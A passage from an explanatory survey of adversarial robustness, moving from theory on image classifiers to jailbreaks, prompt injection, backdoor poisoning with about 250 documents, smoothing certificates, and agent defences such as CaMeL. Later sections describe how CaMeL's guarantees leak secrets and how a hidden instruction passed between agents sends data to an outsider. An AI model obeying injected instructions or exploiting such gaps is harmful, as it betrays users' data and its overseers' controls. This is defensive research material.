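The proof also uses an unusual learner, which trains a robust model on each of many random subsets of the data and lets the models vote. Each subset includes each example with a probability of one half. For some classes of rules, no learner that must output a single rule from the class can succeed, however much data it has. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying a similar vote with adversarially trained networks, but their proof assumes that each model has the lowest possible robust error on its subset, which adversarial training of a deep network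 does not guarantee.

### When the classifier is too simple

Schmidt and colleagues also study data in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. This need for more data comes from the linear classifier. A classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust.

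This result suggests that rounding should help on handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but not on colour photographs. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing the first layer of a network with a fixed layer that ignores small changes to black or white pixels. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust on the digits, but a similar layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Rounding therefore helped deep networks too, but only on images that resembled the data in the theorem. The robust decision trees described earlier also benefited from the digits being almost entirely black and white.

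In other cases, no amount of data makes a simple classifier robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses similar data, in which each feature agrees with the class 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, their sum averages 800 for class + and −800 for class −, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is wrong only about 0.003% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, more than enough to reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only one feature resists the attack but is wrong 49% of the time.

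Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a fixed level in such cases, no matter how many features there are. Rounding the features before adding them up brings the robust error back down to 0.003%. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, though someone who studied only those might attribute it to the task.

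A robust classifier can also be far more complex than an accurate one. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no features, and a table of random coin tosses gives the label for every combination of them. An extra feature is 0.1 for one label and 0 for the other. Without an attacker, a classifier can read the label from the extra feature. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can erase that difference, so a robust classifier has to look up the label in a table with about 10³⁰ entries.

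Nakkiran concludes that, even with enough data and computing power, developers may fail to train robust networks because the networks are too simple. The examples prove only that this is possible, and Nakkiran acknowledges that functions as hard as the random table are unlikely to occur in nature.

### Kernel models as a stand-in for networks

*Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (Wang, 2021), an MIT thesis, finds that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways, and suggests that studying kernels could help explain adversarial examples. It also finds theoretical evidence that accuracy and robustness are more likely than not to be misaligned, so a developer who wants a robust classifier should aim for robustness explicitly.

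Models can fail in similar ways for different reasons. Very wide networks, however, behave almost like kernel models, as kernel-based certificates assume. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the kernel to compute attacks on two-layer networks from the training data and the network's design, without its trained weights. The attacks fooled both the trained networks and the kernel model.

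Networks of ordinary width, trained with larger steps, move away from their initial kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel changes much faster in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and gives more weight to robust features, including new ones. They also found that keeping only the robust features of an ordinarily trained model is not enough for robust classification. A kernel computed before training may therefore explain why a very wide network is easy to fool, but it leaves out much of what adversarial training does.

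### A Gaussian result that does not carry over

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives an example in which a linear classifier behaves quite differently from a deep network. The attacker's budget during training is larger than the distance from zero to the class centre in every feature, so the attacker can move a typical example of one class to where the other class belongs, as if nearly all the labels were wrong. The classifier can still learn to label unaltered inputs correctly.

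The reason lies in how training changes each weight. Suppose the centre of class + is 1 in every feature, so the correct weights are positive. The budget is 1.5 and the loss is the negative of the margin. With a step size of 0.5, an average training step lowers a positive weight by 0.25 and raises a negative weight by 1.25. The weight therefore spends five out of every six steps above zero. For a centre at m and any larger budget e, the share of steps above zero is

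(1 + m/e)/2

This share is always more than half, so training is more likely to end with a positive weight than a negative one. But success is not certain, and for m = 1 and e = 20 the share is only 52.5%.

With 100 features and budgets of up to four times m, Hayes obtained perfect accuracy on unaltered test inputs. With a budget of ten times m, accuracy was between 80% and 90% for two loss functions and fluctuated between 0% and 100% for a third. The accuracy of a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about half the full pixel range never rose above 10%, which is what random guessing among ten classes would achieve.

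Hayes concludes that researchers should be cautious about applying results from simple models to real data. However, the comparison changes the data, the classifier and the number of classes at once, so it does not show which change matters. It also measures accuracy without an attacker, after training with budgets that make robust classification impossible. For example, an attacker with a budget of half the pixel range can turn every photograph almost uniformly grey. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is unaffected, because it does not depend on how training changes the weights.

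## What becomes of guarantees for large language models?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and a proof can assume a limit on how far the attacker changes each pixel. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, accepts almost any text and replies with text. Two test-time attacks dominate the research. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while it works for the user.

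Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for large language models than for image classifiers, where researchers have not solved them after a decade of work. Each difficulty they describe removes something that a proof of optimality needs.

### What a proof loses

Proving that an attack or defence is optimal requires a numerical measure of damage. For a classifier, this can be the share of wrong labels. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. One answer might describe a dangerous procedure vaguely but correctly, and another in detail but with a mistake. Without a rule for ranking these answers, "the worst attack" has no definite meaning. The optimal defence is similarly hard to define, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer.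 A fair comparison must therefore also measure how useful the model remains across an open-ended range of tasks.

The set of attacks also has no natural limit. For images, it makes sense to limit attackers to small changes, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer. But a harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so every possible prompt counts. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. The set still needs some exclusions, since a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful text learns nothing new. No upper bound can be proved until the set of attacks is agreed.

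Even with a goal and a limit, attackers would struggle to find the worst prompt. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a search cannot take a small step along the gradient as it can with pixels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues cite evidence that people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A weak search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound may be far too low. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defences with adaptive attacks.

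The lower bound may itself be wrong, because researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose an attack produces 100 answers and the judge flags 40 of them, but 15 of those are harmless and the judge misses 5 harmful ones. The reported success rate is 40%, although the true rate is 30%. If the developer adds a filter that works like the judge, it blocks the 40 flagged answers and the measured success rate falls to zero, but the 5 harmful answers the judge missed still get through.

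An attack can be optimal only against a specified defender. Companies often change their models and filters without notice, so researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment or tell which system they tested.

### Four objections and the replies

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, including that the field has simply moved on to real problems. Pixel budgets were always a stand-in for real threats, and researchers could invent similar limits for text. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable even if nobody can quantify the harm. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend narrow, formal problems, because researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving broader ones.

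Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image-recognition errors, because a language model must never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole in some pictures but not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This makes it hard to define what the model must never say, let alone check that it never says it.

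Some argue that developers can make failures rare enough in practice by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. Critics accept that this protects users, but warn that secrecy and complexity prevent the rigorous testing that would reveal serious flaws.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement in the worst case. The two kinds of improvement are hard to tell apart. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, for example, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tasks containing prompt injections on GPT-5.5 without any added defence, and no attack succeeded. They warn that this may reflect the attacks in their benchmark and does not show that the model would resist stronger, adaptive ones.

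### Simpler problems with known answers

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They find both certificates and attacks weak for language models. Certificates do not scale to models this large and outputs this varied. Attacks are also harder to check. If an attack on an image classifier fails with an unlimited budget, the test is faulty, but automated attacks on language models can fail even when the attacker may write anything.

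Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems whose results anyone can measure. Researchers could test whether a model uses slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They could also train a model to reveal a key only in response to a hidden phrase, and see whether an attack can extract the key. The evaluator knows that a successful input exists, so a search that finds nothing has failed. Exact verifiers similarly showed how often attacks on small image classifiers fail. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend open models, fixed versions and public leaderboards.

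Simple tests may miss real threats. People have jailbroken leading models merely by rewording requests, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs also work better for text than similar detectors did for images, and testing the model alone would not measure the filters' effect.

### Poisoning by number instead of share

The limits on poisoning in earlier sections mostly depend on the attacker's share of the data. A fixed number of poisoned points shifts a mean less as the data set grows. Adding 250 ones to a million numbers between 0 and 1 raises the mean by at most 0.00025. With 20 million numbers, the largest possible rise is one twentieth of that.

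In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did not see this dilution in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

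The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. It did not succeed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they continued training existing models. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

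These results are compatible with theorems about the fraction of data that is poisoned. A limit such as v/(1 − v) concerns the error over all inputs, and a model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase can have a very low overall error. Nearest-neighbour classifiers show how a fixed number of poisoned points can be enough. If five neighbours vote, three poisoned points in an otherwise empty region decide every prediction there, however many clean points lie elsewhere. Similarly, clean text that rarely contains the phrase may do little to counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison.

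Neither 100 nor 250 documents is a proven threshold. A better attack might need fewer, and more complex behaviour might need more. Further training on clean text weakened a second type of backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from this early stage survive realistic safety training.

A partition-and-vote defence would need at least 500 models to certify against 250 inserted documents. If the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model were divided among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

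### Certificates for a few changed words

Some certificates for text hold only if the attacker changes no more than a set number of words or characters. The methods that produce them resemble randomised smoothing, but hide or alter parts of the text at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

Suppose a prompt has 100 words. The system makes many copies that each show the model a random 10 of the words, and refuses the request if most copies lead to a refusal. If an attacker replaces three words, the share of possible copies that contain none of the three is

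90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 ≈ 72.7%

These copies are the same as before the attack, so at most 27.3% of the votes can change. If 95% of the copies led to a refusal before the attack, at least 67.7% still do. The same calculation guarantees this refusal if an attacker replaces five words, but not six.

A model may not understand a prompt with most of its words missing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, therefore leave the structural parts of the prompt intact and train the model to cope with gaps in the rest. They report that their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3, an open model, from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified limit.

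SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a more realistic one, estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee therefore applies to attacks that behave like the known ones, and may not hold for a new attack that behaves differently.

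Even a certificate without such an assumption covers only prompts that differ from a given prompt in a few places. This is useful against an attacker who can alter only part of a text, but a user attempting a jailbreak can write an entirely new prompt.

### Guarantees outside the model

Developers can get a stronger guarantee against prompt injection by restricting what untrusted text can cause, regardless of how the model processes it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which does this for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email.

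Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague, Julie. CaMeL gives this request to one language model, which writes a short program to fetch the applications, have them summarised and send the summary to Julie. A second language model reads the applications and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. An instruction hidden in an application can spoil the summary, but cannot make the program send another email.

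Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. A plan based on trusted information determines which tool calls the agent can make. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add one. The guarantee needs no limit on the attacker's text and no judge, because a tool call is either in the plan or not. It also holds whatever the second model does, so nobody has to analyse that model.

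The guarantee does not protect against jailbreaks, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. It also does not ensure that the summary is accurate or that the emails the plan permits contain no secrets. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and can enforce additional policies, such as sending private data only to people who may read it. *SPA* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend on someone writing correct and complete policies for each tool.

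FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), instead attaches standard trust and secrecy labels to data. If an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them. One untrusted document could therefore block many later actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES avoids this by also keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

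### Gaps in the proof and costs in use

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program starts with a public variable set to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable then reveals that the balance is high. The other leak arises because CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python, whose features make strong guarantees difficult to establish in advance.

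Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that every program in it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing secret inputs cannot affect the probabilities of public results, apart from what someone can learn from whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results. A computer has checked the proof, which also covers the software that calls the language model. Programs can relax the rule for trust, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find. In tests on banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

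CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked one agent for job applications and passed a summary to another agent to deliver. The second agent treated the coordinator's whole message, including an instruction hidden in the applications, as a trusted request and emailed the data to an outsider. They prove that control-flow integrity fails in every hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can request any combination of tool calls.

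Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five language models, injections succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Although the 0.2% rate is low, the proof shows that protecting each agent separately leaves a general weakness.

Protection makes agents less useful, partly because the planning model has to write a program for data it has not seen. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the strongest two. These figures exclude the effect of additional policies, which halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed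 in the comparison by Garby and colleagues.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use a programming language with strict types to reduce this drawback. Their system, ELBA, checks every program the language model writes and rejects the program before it runs if its types do not match the policy. ELBA makes further checks while the program runs. Unlike in CaMeL, the agent may read untrusted data and then decide what to do next, but reading such data restricts what it is allowed to do.

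All four language models they tested resisted every standard attack in the benchmark even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case by making any part of the agent that read an injection carry out the attacker's instructions. This works like a relaxation, because it assumes that every injection persuades the model. The table shows the results of 735 attacks on each model:

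| Model | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed with policies | Attacks resisted without policies | Tasks completed without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 351 | 425 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 312 | 460 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 338 | 621 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 294 | 540 | 494 |

The policies stopped every attack but also blocked legitimate actions, so the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. In a separate comparison on workplace messaging tasks, ELBA with policies completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. The number of tasks that protected agents can still complete therefore depends heavily on the design, and neither system comes with a proof that a better design is impossible.
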